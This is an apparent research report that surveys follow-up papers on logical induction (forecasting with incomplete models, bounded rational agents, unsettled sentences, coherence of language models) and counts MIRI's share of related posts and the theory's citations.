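The first conference paper on logical induction was a shorter version of the preprint, by the same five authors. Most later papers applied the idea of traders beyond theorems, to predicting observations, making decisions, pricing claims that no event will settle, and testing language models. None of them proves anything new about logical inductors as the preprint defined them.

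### The conference version

In the TARK paper, Garrabrant and colleagues keep the definitions of the deductive process, the market and the criterion, but describe trading strategies mostly in words. They state twelve theorems. One is that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, and the other eleven are about how any logical inductor behaves. They sketch the arguments for convergence and provability induction.

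The TARK paper also lists fewer desirable properties, twelve instead of the preprint's seventeen, and logical inductors satisfy all twelve. It omits the theorems on calibration, pseudorandom sequences and conditioning, but still lists all three properties. The paper ends with some remaining drawbacks. The known algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not choose what to reason about. It is also unclear whether logical inductors reason well about what would follow from a false assumption, or whether they can use old evidence, meaning facts learned before considering the hypothesis they support.

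One of the remaining theorems is about programs that never halt. Suppose an efficient rule generates an endless list of such programs, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The market's probability that the nth program halts within f(n) steps approaches 0 as n grows, even if the axioms cannot prove that these programs run forever. In that case, the market's probability that a given program ever halts converges to a value above 0.

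The paper also explains why self-trust needs a second theorem, beyond the one that equates today's price with today's expectation of the later price. A market could satisfy the first theorem and still not trust its later prices. Suppose it prices φ at 50 cents and expects the later price to be $0 if φ is true and $1 if φ is false. The expected later price is 50 cents, as the first theorem requires, but the market expects the actual later price to be exactly wrong.

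The stronger theorem is roughly that the market's price for φ, conditional on its later price for φ being above p, is at least about p. This can't hold exactly, because φ might be the sentence "the market's later price for this sentence will be below p", which is false if the later price is above p. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by making the condition take effect gradually as the later price rises past p.

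All of this was already in the preprint. The TARK paper summarises its five authors' own theory and does not build on it, so it does not count as follow-up work. It did give later authors a refereed version to cite.

### Betting on partial models

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) turned the general markets of the January 2017 forum post into a forecasting method. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to every possible course of events. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the forecasts eventually become reliable, even about the distant future. But the forecaster has to run all its hypotheses, so it is more complex than any of them, and an environment more complex than the forecaster cannot be on the list. Other methods assume nothing about the environment and guarantee only that they will do about as well as the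 best available hypothesis, usually just for short-term forecasts.

Kosoy's method is for environments that are too complex to model in full but have some simple features. Suppose a forecaster observes bits in pairs, and the second bit of each pair always repeats the first. Even if the forecaster can never learn to predict the first bits, it should still learn to expect the repetition.

An *incomplete model* is a convex set M of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. In this example, M contains every distribution under which the second bit repeats the first. Another incomplete model might contain every distribution under which each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each of these values always has a probability of at least 0.1. This covers any process seen through a sensor that outputs one of the three values at random 30% of the time.

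The main theorem starts from any countable list of incomplete models. It says that there is a forecaster F such that, for every model M on the list that contains the true distribution,

d_n(F_n(x), M_n(x)) → 0 with probability 1.

Here F_n(x) is the forecast after the first n observations of the sequence x, M_n(x) is roughly what M implies given those observations, and d_n measures distance. Several incomplete models can be true of the same environment, and the forecasts converge to all of them. With the paired bits, the forecaster comes to assign probability near 1 to the repetition in the next pair and in the pair a hundred steps later.

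The distance has to change with n, or the theorem would be trivial. On a fixed scale, differences between two sequences matter less the later they occur, so any forecast that agreed with past observations would get ever closer to the truth, even if it predicted the future badly. Kosoy therefore shifts the scale forward as n increases. The choice of scale determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable.

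Gamblers, Kosoy's version of traders, push the forecasts towards the models. Suppose the model in which 0, 1 and 2 each have a probability of at least 0.1 is true, but the forecaster gives 2 a probability of only 0.02. A gambler can then pay 2 cents for a share that is worth a dollar if the next observation is a 2. The share is worth at least 10 cents on average, so the gambler expects to gain at least 8 cents. If the forecaster kept making this mistake, the gambler's profits would grow without limit, which the market's prices prevent.

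Kosoy uses the Hahn–Banach theorem to get such a gambler for every model. By this theorem, a plane can separate a point from a suitable convex set, which is why M has to be convex. If the forecast lies outside M, the separating plane corresponds to a bet that is profitable on average under every distribution in M. The rest of the proof uses the theory of fair games to show that the forecasts converge with probability 1, which is a stronger result than showing that gamblers expect to profit when the forecasts don't converge.

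Kosoy describes the method as a generalisation of logical induction. In addition to the changes in the forum post, it allows random observations, whereas logical induction's deductive process is deterministic. Defensive forecasting, an existing method, uses similar ideas but gives only a single probability for the next bit.

Kosoy leaves out computation, as in the forum post. The convergence is also weaker than a Bayesian forecaster achieves when the truth is among its hypotheses. The paper counts as an extension because it generalises the definition of a logical inductor, but it would count as an application if application came before extension in the grading order.

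### Hypotheses that bid to make decisions

In the forum's five-and-ten problem, an agent chooses badly forever because its estimates for untaken actions can stay wrong. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoided this problem by not defining a value for untaken actions. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, and in each round t it chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1.

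They illustrate the difficulty with a choice they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in that round, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew everything its program implied would know which option it was going to take and see that the other was better, so it could never choose the better option. A theory for limited agents should at least imply that they learn to take the sure 1/2.

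The theory compares the agent with a class of *hypotheses*, such as all those computable within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward h_t, and the agent estimates the reward it will get, e_t. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where h_t is greater than e_t. To test a hypothesis, the agent follows its recommendation in some set of rounds M. The hypothesis's record up to round T is the sum of r_t − h_t over the rounds in M so far, where r_t is the reward the agent received. The record falls whenever a promise is too high.

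An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* (BRIA) if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- For every hypothesis in the class, either the agent rejects it only finitely many times, or the hypothesis's record falls to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

An agent can ignore a tempting promise forever only if it has kept testing the hypothesis that makes it and found that the hypothesis promises too much. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis always recommends the sure 1/2 and promises exactly 1/2. Its record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. The agent's estimates are therefore at least 1/2 from some round on, and by the other condition its average reward must be at least 1/2 too. Because the other option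 pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent must take the 1/2 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

To construct a BRIA, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. The hypothesis with the highest bid chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns. Each also gets a small allowance every round, for example 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so one that has lost everything can eventually bid again. But the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, which stops the agent from overestimating its rewards in the long run. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

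The paper's *folk theorem* concerns two BRIAs that play the same game against each other in every round. A player's maximin value is the most it can guarantee itself by sticking to one action, whatever the other player does. If a probability distribution over pairs of actions gives both players more than their maximin values on average, then there are pairs of BRIAs whose long-run pattern of play is as close to that distribution as one likes. Conversely, if the BRIAs' hypotheses include the simplest strategies, such as always playing the same action, both players must get at least their maximin values on average in the long run.

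For example, suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.8 and the other gets nothing. Each player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Since 0.6 is more than that, two BRIAs can learn to cooperate nearly all the time. This is surprising because each tries to maximize only its reward in the current round, and defecting always gives a higher reward, whatever the opponent does.

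Cooperation can survive if the two agents always test defection in the same rounds. Suppose a hypothesis recommends defecting and promises a reward of 0.7. When both agents test it together, each gets 0.2, and the hypothesis's record worsens. But if one tests it while the other cooperates, the tester gets 0.8 and the hypothesis looks better than promised. The theorem therefore shows only that some BRIAs cooperate. Standard learning methods that minimise regret, however, must converge to defection in this game, because they compare each reward with what another action would have earned.

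Oesterheld and colleagues say that logical induction partly inspired their theory, and cite the TARK version. They considered maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities, but rejected this because of the problems with untaken actions. Having the agent sometimes choose at random would help, but they did not want to require that of a rational agent. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor with pseudorandom exploration, and ask whether a modified criterion could also give their agents coherent beliefs.

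The paper contains no logical inductor, and its theorems don't depend on the 2016 work. It counts as an application because it reuses part of that work's central construction, a list of efficient programs that compete under limited budgets, though a stricter reader could call it only a mention.

### Sentences that never settle

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) wanted traders to bet on whether a sentence is true, even if no proof, refutation or observation will ever settle it. They criticized logical induction on three points. It ignores the connection between "some number has property P" and the claims that particular numbers have it. It takes a set of axioms for granted, when ideally people would trust axioms because traders who rely on them make money. It is also hard to extend beyond formal logic.

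Some claims are easy to bet on even without a fixed date. A share in "Bob will die" can pay a dollar when he dies. A share in "Bob is immortal" can pay a dollar immediately, which the owner must return if Bob dies. It is harder to bet on the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number. The claim is false, but it holds if you check only the numbers up to 10, because 10 is the largest, and the same is true for any other limit. A share valued by these checks would be worth a dollar every day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable rule can make the value of every share converge to the right answer once the market includes sentences with four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is".

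Their solution adapts a game devised by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. A *verifier* defends the sentence and a *falsifier* attacks it. If the sentence begins with "there is an x", the verifier names a finite set of numbers and must defend the claim that at least one of them works. If it begins with "for every x", the falsifier names a finite set, and the verifier must defend the claim for all of them. This continues until they reach a statement that a calculation or observation can settle, and the winner gets a dollar. In the example about the largest number, the verifier might name 5 and 80, and the falsifier would then win by naming 81.

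A share in a sentence is the right to play the verifier in its game. The traders are efficient programs that decide both what to buy and how to play. The market sets the price of each sentence so that traders buy equal numbers of shares in it and in its negation, then makes the two sides play each other. Together, the traders win exactly as many games as they lose, so, as in the preprint, no single trader can get rich without limit. But finding the prices no longer requires a fixed-point theorem, because a trader's order for a sentence depends only on that sentence's price and never increases as the price rises, which makes the balancing price easy to find.

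The price of every sentence converges. If the verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable falsifier, the price approaches a dollar, because otherwise a trader could keep buying cheap shares and winning with that strategy. If the falsifier has such a strategy, the price approaches zero.

The theorem does not cover every true sentence. For example, every program either halts or runs forever, so for every program x there is a number y such that x either halts within y steps or never halts. To win reliably, the verifier would need a computable way to find y for any program, which would solve the halting problem. The falsifier has no winning strategy either, since some verifier will happen to name large enough numbers for whatever programs the falsifier picks. The theorem therefore allows the market's price for this sentence to converge to anything. A logical inductor over Peano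 arithmetic would have its price converge to 1, because the sentence has a short proof.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that their result is somewhat weak for this reason, and that the limiting prices would not be probabilities in the usual sense. They present their market as an alternative to logical induction, but it counts as an application because it uses the same combined trader and spending limits to solve a different problem.

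### Traders against language models

A search of arXiv, a preprint repository, up to early December 2026 found only one paper from 2025 or 2026 that might count as building on logical induction. Such a search can easily miss relevant papers. Kosoy's abstract, for example, does not mention logical induction, and the paper calls traders "gamblers".

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, uses traders to measure how well a language model understands what it says. The traders bet against the probabilities that the model gives to related statements. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 90% and its negation 25%. A trader who sells half a share of each collects 57.5 cents and will have to pay out exactly 50 cents, for a certain profit of 7.5 cents. In general, if the model's probability for φ is q(φ) and a trader buys x(φ) shares of it, the guaranteed profit is

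min over w of Σ x(φ)·(w(φ) − q(φ)),

where w ranges over all logically possible ways of making the statements true (1) or false (0). The number of shares bought and sold may not exceed one in total. By Dragonevskiy's definition, a model understands a vocabulary to degree (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k related statements can guarantee a profit above ε. A computer can check this efficiently for any fixed k, but checking that a model is fully coherent is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient method is known.

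One theorem concerns language models trained in the usual way, to predict text. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts φ and half from one who denies it, and the two write in different styles. A model that predicts the text perfectly might give φ a probability of 70% when a question is in the first author's style and 30% when it is in the other's. A trader could then buy a share in φ at 30 cents and sell one at 70, gaining 40 cents whether or not φ is true. More data would not remove the gap. Dragonevskiy agrees that a model predicting text should treat style as evidence about the author, but the style in which someone asks a question is not evidence of whether φ is true.

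In experiments on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, traders could guarantee profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Training a model against such a trader cut the profits from bets on negations about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded calibration solved this problem, but at 7 billion parameters the model became almost certain of its answer to most questions, as well as almost perfectly coherent.

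These traders have no guaranteed profit against a model that is certain of a falsehood and gives its negation a probability of 0. A logical inductor with such beliefs would lose money, because the theorem prover eventually settles the bets. Dragonevskiy borrows the idea of a trader with limited abilities, but not the budgets, the succession of days or the theorem prover, so the paper is an application of logical induction only on a generous reading.

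Other recent papers cover similar subjects but do not use the theory. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) ask how hard it is to compute probabilities for the sentences of arithmetic. They prove that no computable function can obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 1, though the limit of a computable process can. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are such a limit. They end by looking for a computable function that in some sense learns logic. The 2016 preprint provides something close to this, but they do not cite logical induction. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions. They build on reflective oracles and on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent.

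### What the papers had that the posts lacked

| Year | Paper | Venue | Peer review | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Garrabrant and colleagues | TARK proceedings | Yes | Exposition |
| 2017 | Kosoy | arXiv | No | Extension |
| 2023 | Oesterheld and colleagues | TARK proceedings | Yes | Application |
| 2024 | Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh | arXiv | No | Application |
| 2026 | Dragonevskiy | arXiv | No | Application (borderline) |

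Ten years have produced one extension and three applications, and only one of these four papers was peer reviewed. The count depends heavily on what counts as reusing the central construction. Requiring traders with limited budgets would exclude Dragonevskiy's paper, and requiring the fixed-point step would leave only Kosoy's.

The papers therefore added more by developing ideas into theories that a reader can follow without knowing the preprint than by going through peer review. Kosoy says that the paper assumes no knowledge of logical inductors. The difference between the papers and the forum posts is clearest in the work on decisions. The posts contain many counterexamples and a positive theorem with demanding assumptions, while Oesterheld and colleagues give a general criterion, prove that agents can meet it and work out how much computing time they need. Among these posts and papers,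 only Dragonevskiy's paper tests anything on a real AI system.

The forum posts added more to the original theory than the papers did. They include the proof that logical inductors do not form a convex set and Kosoy's bound on how much a trader can win by a given day. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two things the theory still lacked: upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can do, and useful estimates of how much computation it needs for particular tasks. None of these papers supplies either for logical inductors.

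## What share came from MIRI's staff and affiliates?

MIRI's staff and affiliates have written a little under half of the forum posts on logical induction since 2016, and about a third of the posts that extend or apply the theory. These figures come from a new count, as nobody seems to have published any. They include only posts whose author had a tie to MIRI when the post appeared. If posts by anyone with an earlier or later tie are included, the shares rise to about two-thirds and four-fifths.

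### The list of posts

The count starts from the "Logical Induction" list on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, where users attach topic tags to posts. The list had 38 entries on 18 March 2026. Two are older than the theory: a 2012 post by a user called gRR and a July 2015 post by Garrabrant about the failure of an earlier approach. Eight others appear to be about something else, including "Gödel Refute", "Morality as Nash Equilibrium" and "ECONOMIC DEFCON 2", an article on the economy. Removing these ten leaves 28 entries.

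Dropping the eight off-topic posts raises MIRI's share, since people with no known tie to it wrote all of them. A cutoff based on readers' votes would be a more mechanical rule, but one high enough to exclude all eight would also exclude relevant posts. The eight scored between −11 and 6 points, while Garrabrant's proof that logical inductors do not form a convex set has 5, and Mennen's post on uncomputable data has 4.

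Three of the included posts are also doubtful, judging by their titles. Donald Hobson's is about getting research help from narrow AI, and Peter Chatain's is about Occam's razor. The third announces a 2025 paper on infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the true environment may not be among one's hypotheses.

Two of the 28 posts have no author in the list. One is a June 2020 transcript called "Radical Probabilism", which is counted as Demski's because Demski used the same title for a post that August. The other is the infra-Bayesian announcement, which is counted as Kosoy's because it appears among the posts on Kosoy's profile. That gives Demski eight posts, Garrabrant five, and Kosoy and Diffractor two each. Seven other people wrote the remaining eleven. If all four of the named writers had a tie to MIRI at some time, and none of the other seven did, MIRI's share would be 17 of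 28, or 61%, though the dates complicate this figure.

### Who was at MIRI, and when

MIRI (2015) announced that Garrabrant was joining its full-time research team that December, nine months before the preprint. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* still listed Garrabrant's new posts under "MIRI staff and interns", and the last of Garrabrant's five tagged posts is from July 2020. All five therefore count as staff posts.

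Demski was on MIRI's staff when six of the eight appeared. MIRI (2016) reported that Demski had accepted a research fellowship and would start in late 2016 or early 2017. Demski's earliest post on the list came later, in February 2018. On 8 August 2024, Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations research team and that Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month. The two "Market Logic" posts appeared in November 2025, so they count as an outsider's. MIRI's staff page, *Our Team*, still listed Demski in December 2024, so a name on that page is weak evidence of current employment.

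Kosoy fits the definition of an affiliate almost perfectly. In a disclosure on the forum, Kosoy explained that a MIRI research associate receives funding from MIRI but is not an employee and does not know its internal secrets. It is unclear when Kosoy became one. Filan (2022), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, introduced Kosoy as a research associate in April 2022, more than five years after the January 2017 post on general markets. An early tie is likely, because Kosoy had been doing alignment research since about 2015 and is named in the 2016 preprint's acknowledgements. This report tentatively counts the January 2017 post as an affiliate's.

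By June 2025, Kosoy's profile listed two research groups, CORAL and ALTER, and the Technion, a university in Israel, but not MIRI. The infra-Bayesian announcement came two months earlier and counts as an outsider's work.

The hardest cases to classify date from summer 2018, when MIRI ran a ten-week research internship. MIRI (2018) reported six interns without naming them and expected one more in the fall. That August, CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, reported on a weekend workshop for research interns from both organisations. Seven people attended for MIRI, including Alex Mennen and Alex Appel. Interns count as affiliates because an internship is a formal tie.

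Mennen has two posts on the list. The extension to uncomputable data appeared in August 2017, a year before the internship, so it counts as an outsider's work. The other, on the difference between logical and mathematical uncertainty, appeared on 26 June 2018. A ten-week programme that finished by the end of August must have started by 23 June, so Mennen was probably an intern by then. The internship also puts Mennen among the people who had a tie at some time, which raises their share from 61% to 68% (19 of 28).

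Diffractor is apparently the forum name of Appel, who later worked with Kosoy; MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* credits the two of them with infra-Bayesianism. Diffractor's tagged posts appeared on 27 September and 28 November 2018, after the summer internship had ended, so they count as an outsider's, but it is a close call. CHAI named seven MIRI participants, and MIRI had six summer interns and one still to come. If Appel was the one still to come, one or both posts may have appeared during the internship. If not, some of the work behind the September post could easily date from the summer.

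Other authors' closest tie to MIRI was its summer school, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) collects the posts that participants wrote for the Alignment Forum on 22 August 2019, a day the programme set aside for writing. Wentworth's *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* is the first of them. Hobson also took part, though none of Hobson's four tagged posts dates from that day. MIRI's newsletter listed Wentworth's post separately from those by staff and interns, so Wentworth and Hobson both count as outsiders.

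Diffractor and Mennen had ties to MIRI, however. Pace (2019), in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, shows that both wrote posts at MIRI's 2018 programme that July, alongside Garrabrant and Demski. More than 170 people applied for the programme's 30 places, and MIRI described it as one of several efforts to meet its hiring goals and bring more people into alignment research.

Mark Xu, Alex Flint, Parth Athley and Peter Chatain have one post each and no known tie to MIRI. The full coding follows.

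| Author | Posted | Posts | Status when posted | Extensions and applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | Sept 2016 to July 2020 | 5 | Staff | 2 |
| Demski | Feb 2018 to Aug 2020 | 6 | Staff | 0 |
| Demski | Nov 2025 | 2 | Outsider | 2 |
| Kosoy | Jan 2017 | 1 | Affiliate (probable) | 1 |
| Kosoy | Apr 2025 | 1 | Outsider (probable) | 0 |
| Mennen | Aug 2017 | 1 | Outsider | 1 |
| Mennen | June 2018 | 1 | Affiliate (probable) | 0 |
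| Diffractor | Sept and Nov 2018 | 2 | Outsider (uncertain) | 2 |
| Wentworth | Aug 2019 | 1 | Outsider | 1 |
| Hobson | Jan 2019 to Mar 2023 | 4 | Outsider | 1 |
| Xu, Flint, Athley, Chatain | Oct 2018 to Dec 2022 | 4 | Outsider | 0 |

### The share at the time of posting

Staff wrote eleven of the 28 posts and affiliates two, which makes 13, or 46%. Staff alone account for 39%.

These percentages combine two very different periods. Between September 2016 and August 2020, staff and affiliates wrote 13 of the 20 posts, or 65%. They have written none of the eight since, unless Kosoy was still an associate in April 2025. Demski stayed at MIRI for almost four years after August 2020 without adding to the list, so Demski's departure doesn't explain the change. Demski did post on related subjects in that time, including "My Current Take on Counterfactuals" (2021), which doesn't have the tag. By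 May 2026, MIRI's *Team* page listed none of the people who wrote the 28 posts. Of the five people who wrote the 2016 preprint, it still listed only Soares.

The share also depends heavily on Demski. Without his eight posts, staff and affiliates would have written seven of the remaining 20, or 35%. Of the eleven authors, only two were MIRI employees when they wrote at least one of their posts, and two more were affiliates.

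Outsiders wrote two of the three highest-scoring posts on the list, both of them explanatory guides. Flint's guide for software engineers has 163 points and Xu's "An Intuitive Guide to Garrabrant Induction" has 152, behind only Demski's "Radical Probabilism" with 190. A count of posts gives each guide the same weight as a one-paragraph question. It also leaves out comments, where Kosoy gave the bound on a trader's winnings and Eisenstat answered objections to Garrabrant's decision problems.

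### Extensions and applications only

Ten of the 28 posts extend or apply the theory. Seven of them were graded that way earlier: Garrabrant's posts on convexity and on the obstacles for decision theory, Kosoy's post on general markets, Mennen's post on uncomputable data, Diffractor's two posts and Wentworth's theorem. Demski's two "Market Logic" posts also count because they generalise the market, though their definitions are incomplete. The tenth is a short post by Hobson from July 2020, whose title describes a way to optimise arbitrary expressions by querying a logical inductor.

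Only three of these ten (30%) came from people who were staff or affiliates at the time, two from Garrabrant and one from Kosoy, compared with 46% of all posts. The share is lower because Demski's six staff posts are mostly essays that use logical induction to think about rationality or games. They are among the most widely read posts on the list, but they don't prove anything new about logical inductors.

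A more generous count could include two more works. Garrabrant's "Logical Inductors that trust their limits" poses a precise problem, which is a contribution even though nobody solved it. "Radical Probabilism" arguably applies logical induction to a philosophical dispute about how beliefs should change. With both included, staff and affiliates have five of twelve, or 42%.

If we instead count ties to MIRI at any time, apparently everyone on the list who extended or applied logical induction had one, through employment, funding or its summer school. Garrabrant, Demski, Kosoy, Mennen and, if the identification with Appel is right, Diffractor wrote eight of the ten posts. Wentworth and Hobson wrote the other two, and both attended the Summer Fellows Program in 2019.

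A rule based on dates would miss, for example, the connection between MIRI and the "Market Logic" posts. Demski published them about sixteen months after losing the job at MIRI, but they take up unpublished work by Eisenstat, who was still on MIRI's team page in May 2026. Calling the posts independent of MIRI would be strange, but crediting MIRI with them would also be wrong, because it had closed Demski's team.

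### Posts that the tag misses

Users add the tags by hand, often years later, so the list is incomplete. According to an April 2025 copy of LessWrong's tag page, "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory" got its tag around 2021, four years after Garrabrant wrote it. The same copy lists "An Opinionated Look at Inference Rules", which was no longer on the page by March 2026.

Missing posts would matter most if they came mainly from one side. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* suggests that they do, at least for the early years. It has three items about inductors that are not on the tagged list:

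- "Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals", by Benson-Tilsen.
- A guide to notation for inductors, stored with Benson-Tilsen's other papers because the forum could not display its tables.
- "A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors", for which the index gives no author.

Benson-Tilsen worked on the preprint with MIRI staff before becoming a full-time researcher there in June 2017. The first two items therefore count toward MIRI's share, as the work of either an affiliate or a staff member, depending on their dates.

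Three more posts lack the tag. MIRI's September 2020 newsletter announced "The Bayesian Tyrant", Demski's parable about the differences between logical inductors and Bayesians. Diffractor's "When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well" is untagged, though the post it follows up has the tag. The AI Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* page includes "UDT1.01: Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs" without naming its author.

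Adding all six brings the total to 34. MIRI's staff and affiliates wrote at least 16 of these, and 18 if they also wrote the two whose authors are unnamed, so their share rises from 46% to between 47% and 53%. For extensions and applications, the clearest additions are Benson-Tilsen's training scheme, the failed attempt and Diffractor's follow-up. Including these three raises MIRI's share from 30% to between 31% and 38% (four or five of 13).

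A full search of the old IAFF might raise the share further, because posting there was restricted. A search of personal blogs would probably lower it by adding pieces such as Yuan's 2016 introduction, which doesn't appear on a list of LessWrong posts.

### How far the figures could move

The uncertainty in these percentages comes from how people and posts are classified. There are so few posts that reclassifying one changes the overall share by 3.6 percentage points and the share of extensions and applications by 10. The percentages have no margin of error in the usual sense, because the posts are not a random sample.

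MIRI's staff and affiliates wrote between about 36% and 57% of the posts, depending on which work is credited to MIRI and which posts are included. For all 28 posts, the lowest defensible figure is 39%, if only the work of MIRI's employees counts. The highest is 57%, if Kosoy's 2025 announcement and both of Diffractor's posts also count. Leaving out the three posts whose topic is doubtful would give 13 of 25, or 52%, while restoring the eight off-topic ones would give 13 of 36, or 36%.

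MIRI's share of the extensions and applications ranges from 20% to 50%. Its employees wrote two of the ten posts. Including Kosoy's 2017 post brings the count to three, and including Diffractor's posts would bring it to five. Crediting MIRI with Wentworth's theorem, which he wrote at MIRI's summer school, would raise the share to 60%. Whether most of this work came from inside or outside MIRI therefore depends partly on when one intern's contract ended.

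### The papers

Joint authorship hardly affects MIRI's share of the posts, but it greatly affects its share of the papers. Of the four papers that extend or apply logical induction, Kosoy wrote one in 2017, probably as an affiliate. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh wrote another, Dragonevskiy wrote a third, and none of these three has a known tie to MIRI. The fourth, from 2023, is by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. Demski was then on MIRI's staff, and the other two were at Carnegie Mellon University.

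Under whole counting, MIRI gets full credit for this paper because one of its employees is an author. Under fractional counting, it gets a third. One could also divide the credit equally between the two institutions, or give all of it to the institution that led the work, presumably Oesterheld's.

| Rule | MIRI's credit for Oesterheld and colleagues | MIRI's share of the four papers |
|---|---|---|
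| Whole counting | 1 | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Divided among authors | 1/3 | 1⅓ of 4 (33%) |
| Divided among institutions | 1/2 | 1½ of 4 (38%) |
| Leading institution only | 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) |

Kosoy's paper accounts for half of MIRI's credit under whole counting and most of it under every other rule. If Kosoy had no formal tie to MIRI in 2017, MIRI's share would drop to 25% under whole counting and to 8% with credit divided among authors. If Kosoy's paper still counts but Dragonevskiy's borderline paper is left out, the shares would rise to 67% and 44%. These percentages are based on only four papers, one or two of which are credited to MIRI.

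General surveys of AI safety research cover hundreds of papers, so the people compiling them cannot check each author's job history and need simpler rules. One practical rule is to credit an organisation if an author lists it as an affiliation or thanks it for funding. Under this rule, MIRI would get credit for a paper by a research associate like Kosoy only if the paper mentioned MIRI. Another rule is to search the front matter and acknowledgements for the names of known organisations, and to credit fellowship programmes to their hosts. In principle, this would credit MIRI with Wentworth's theorem, but the post does not mention the Summer Fellows Program, so a search would find nothing.

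Such surveys also tend to leave out blog posts, because they are hard to cover evenly. For logical induction, omitting them would remove most of the follow-up work, including every result by Garrabrant, Mennen, Diffractor and Wentworth. A survey limited to the big machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) would miss the papers too, since none of them appeared there.

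## How often is logical induction cited, and in which fields?

According to second-hand counts, the 2016 preprint has about 40 citations, and nine publications cite the TARK paper. The two figures may overlap, and at least one index seems to have credited a citation to the wrong version. A new count in December 2026 found ten citing papers in seven fields, with at most two in any field.

### Several versions, several records

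Authors can cite at least four texts for logical induction. The preprint by Garrabrant and colleagues went through five versions on arXiv between 2016 and 2020. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online series of research reports, posted it on 21 September 2016 as report TR16-154, with the same title and abstract. MIRI's page for the preprint also links to an abridged version. The TARK paper followed in 2017 under a different title.

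"Logical Induction", the preprint by Garrabrant and colleagues, does not seem to have a journal version. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it only as a 2016 arXiv paper, and has a separate record for the group's TARK paper, on pages 221 to 235 of the proceedings. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography instead dates the preprint to 2020, when its last version appeared.

Citation indexes match references to records using details such as the title, authors and year. The titles of the preprint and the TARK paper share only the word "logical", so an index with a record for each will usually count their citations separately. Some papers cite only one version. Kosoy cites only the TARK paper, and Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites only the preprint. Adding the two totals would double-count any paper that cites both. If the preprint has 39 citing papers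 and the TARK paper has nine, the number of different citing papers is between 39 and 48.

Kosoy and Oesterheld and colleagues all cite the TARK version, so someone who looked up only the preprint's citations could also miss some of the most important follow-up work: the one extension and the one peer-reviewed application.

### What the totals include

Secondary web pages have shown 35 citations for the preprint and later 39, one of them marked "influential". The exact dates of these counts are uncertain. The counts probably come from Semantic Scholar, an index run by the Allen Institute for AI, which uses that label. Its software assigns the label using signals such as how often a paper cites the earlier work and in which sections. A citation without the label may still be important to the citing paper, and software that looks at each record separately cannot detect that the main extension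 cites the other version.

The citation index scite lists nine publications that cite the TARK paper and 16 "citation statements", which are passages of text around a citation. One publication can produce several. Scite displays four of the passages, and three of those are nearly identical, so the four contain only two different statements. At that rate, the 16 statements would reduce to about eight, though four passages are too few to establish the true rate. Such duplication often happens when an index includes both a preprint and the published version of the same article.

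One of scite's passages uses the reference key "GBCST16" and apparently comes from *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* (Carré, Gabriel and colleagues, 2021). *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts* lists the reference as "Logical Induction", dated 2016. If the match is right, scite has credited the TARK paper with a citation of the preprint, and the nine publications are then not simply the ones missing from the preprint's total.

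Other indexes would give different counts because they cover different works. OpenAlex, an open catalogue, lists more than 270 million works, including articles, books, datasets and theses. Google Scholar searches the web for anything that looks like a scholarly document, and usually finds more citations than curated databases, along with more duplicates and errors.

Crossref's citation data depend on DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles. EPTCS, which publishes the TARK proceedings, wants DOIs in reference lists because, it tells its authors, Crossref seems to have built the largest citation graph and every node in it is a DOI. arXiv began giving its papers DOIs only in 2022, so for the logical induction preprint's first five years, a paper could cite it correctly without creating a link in such a graph.

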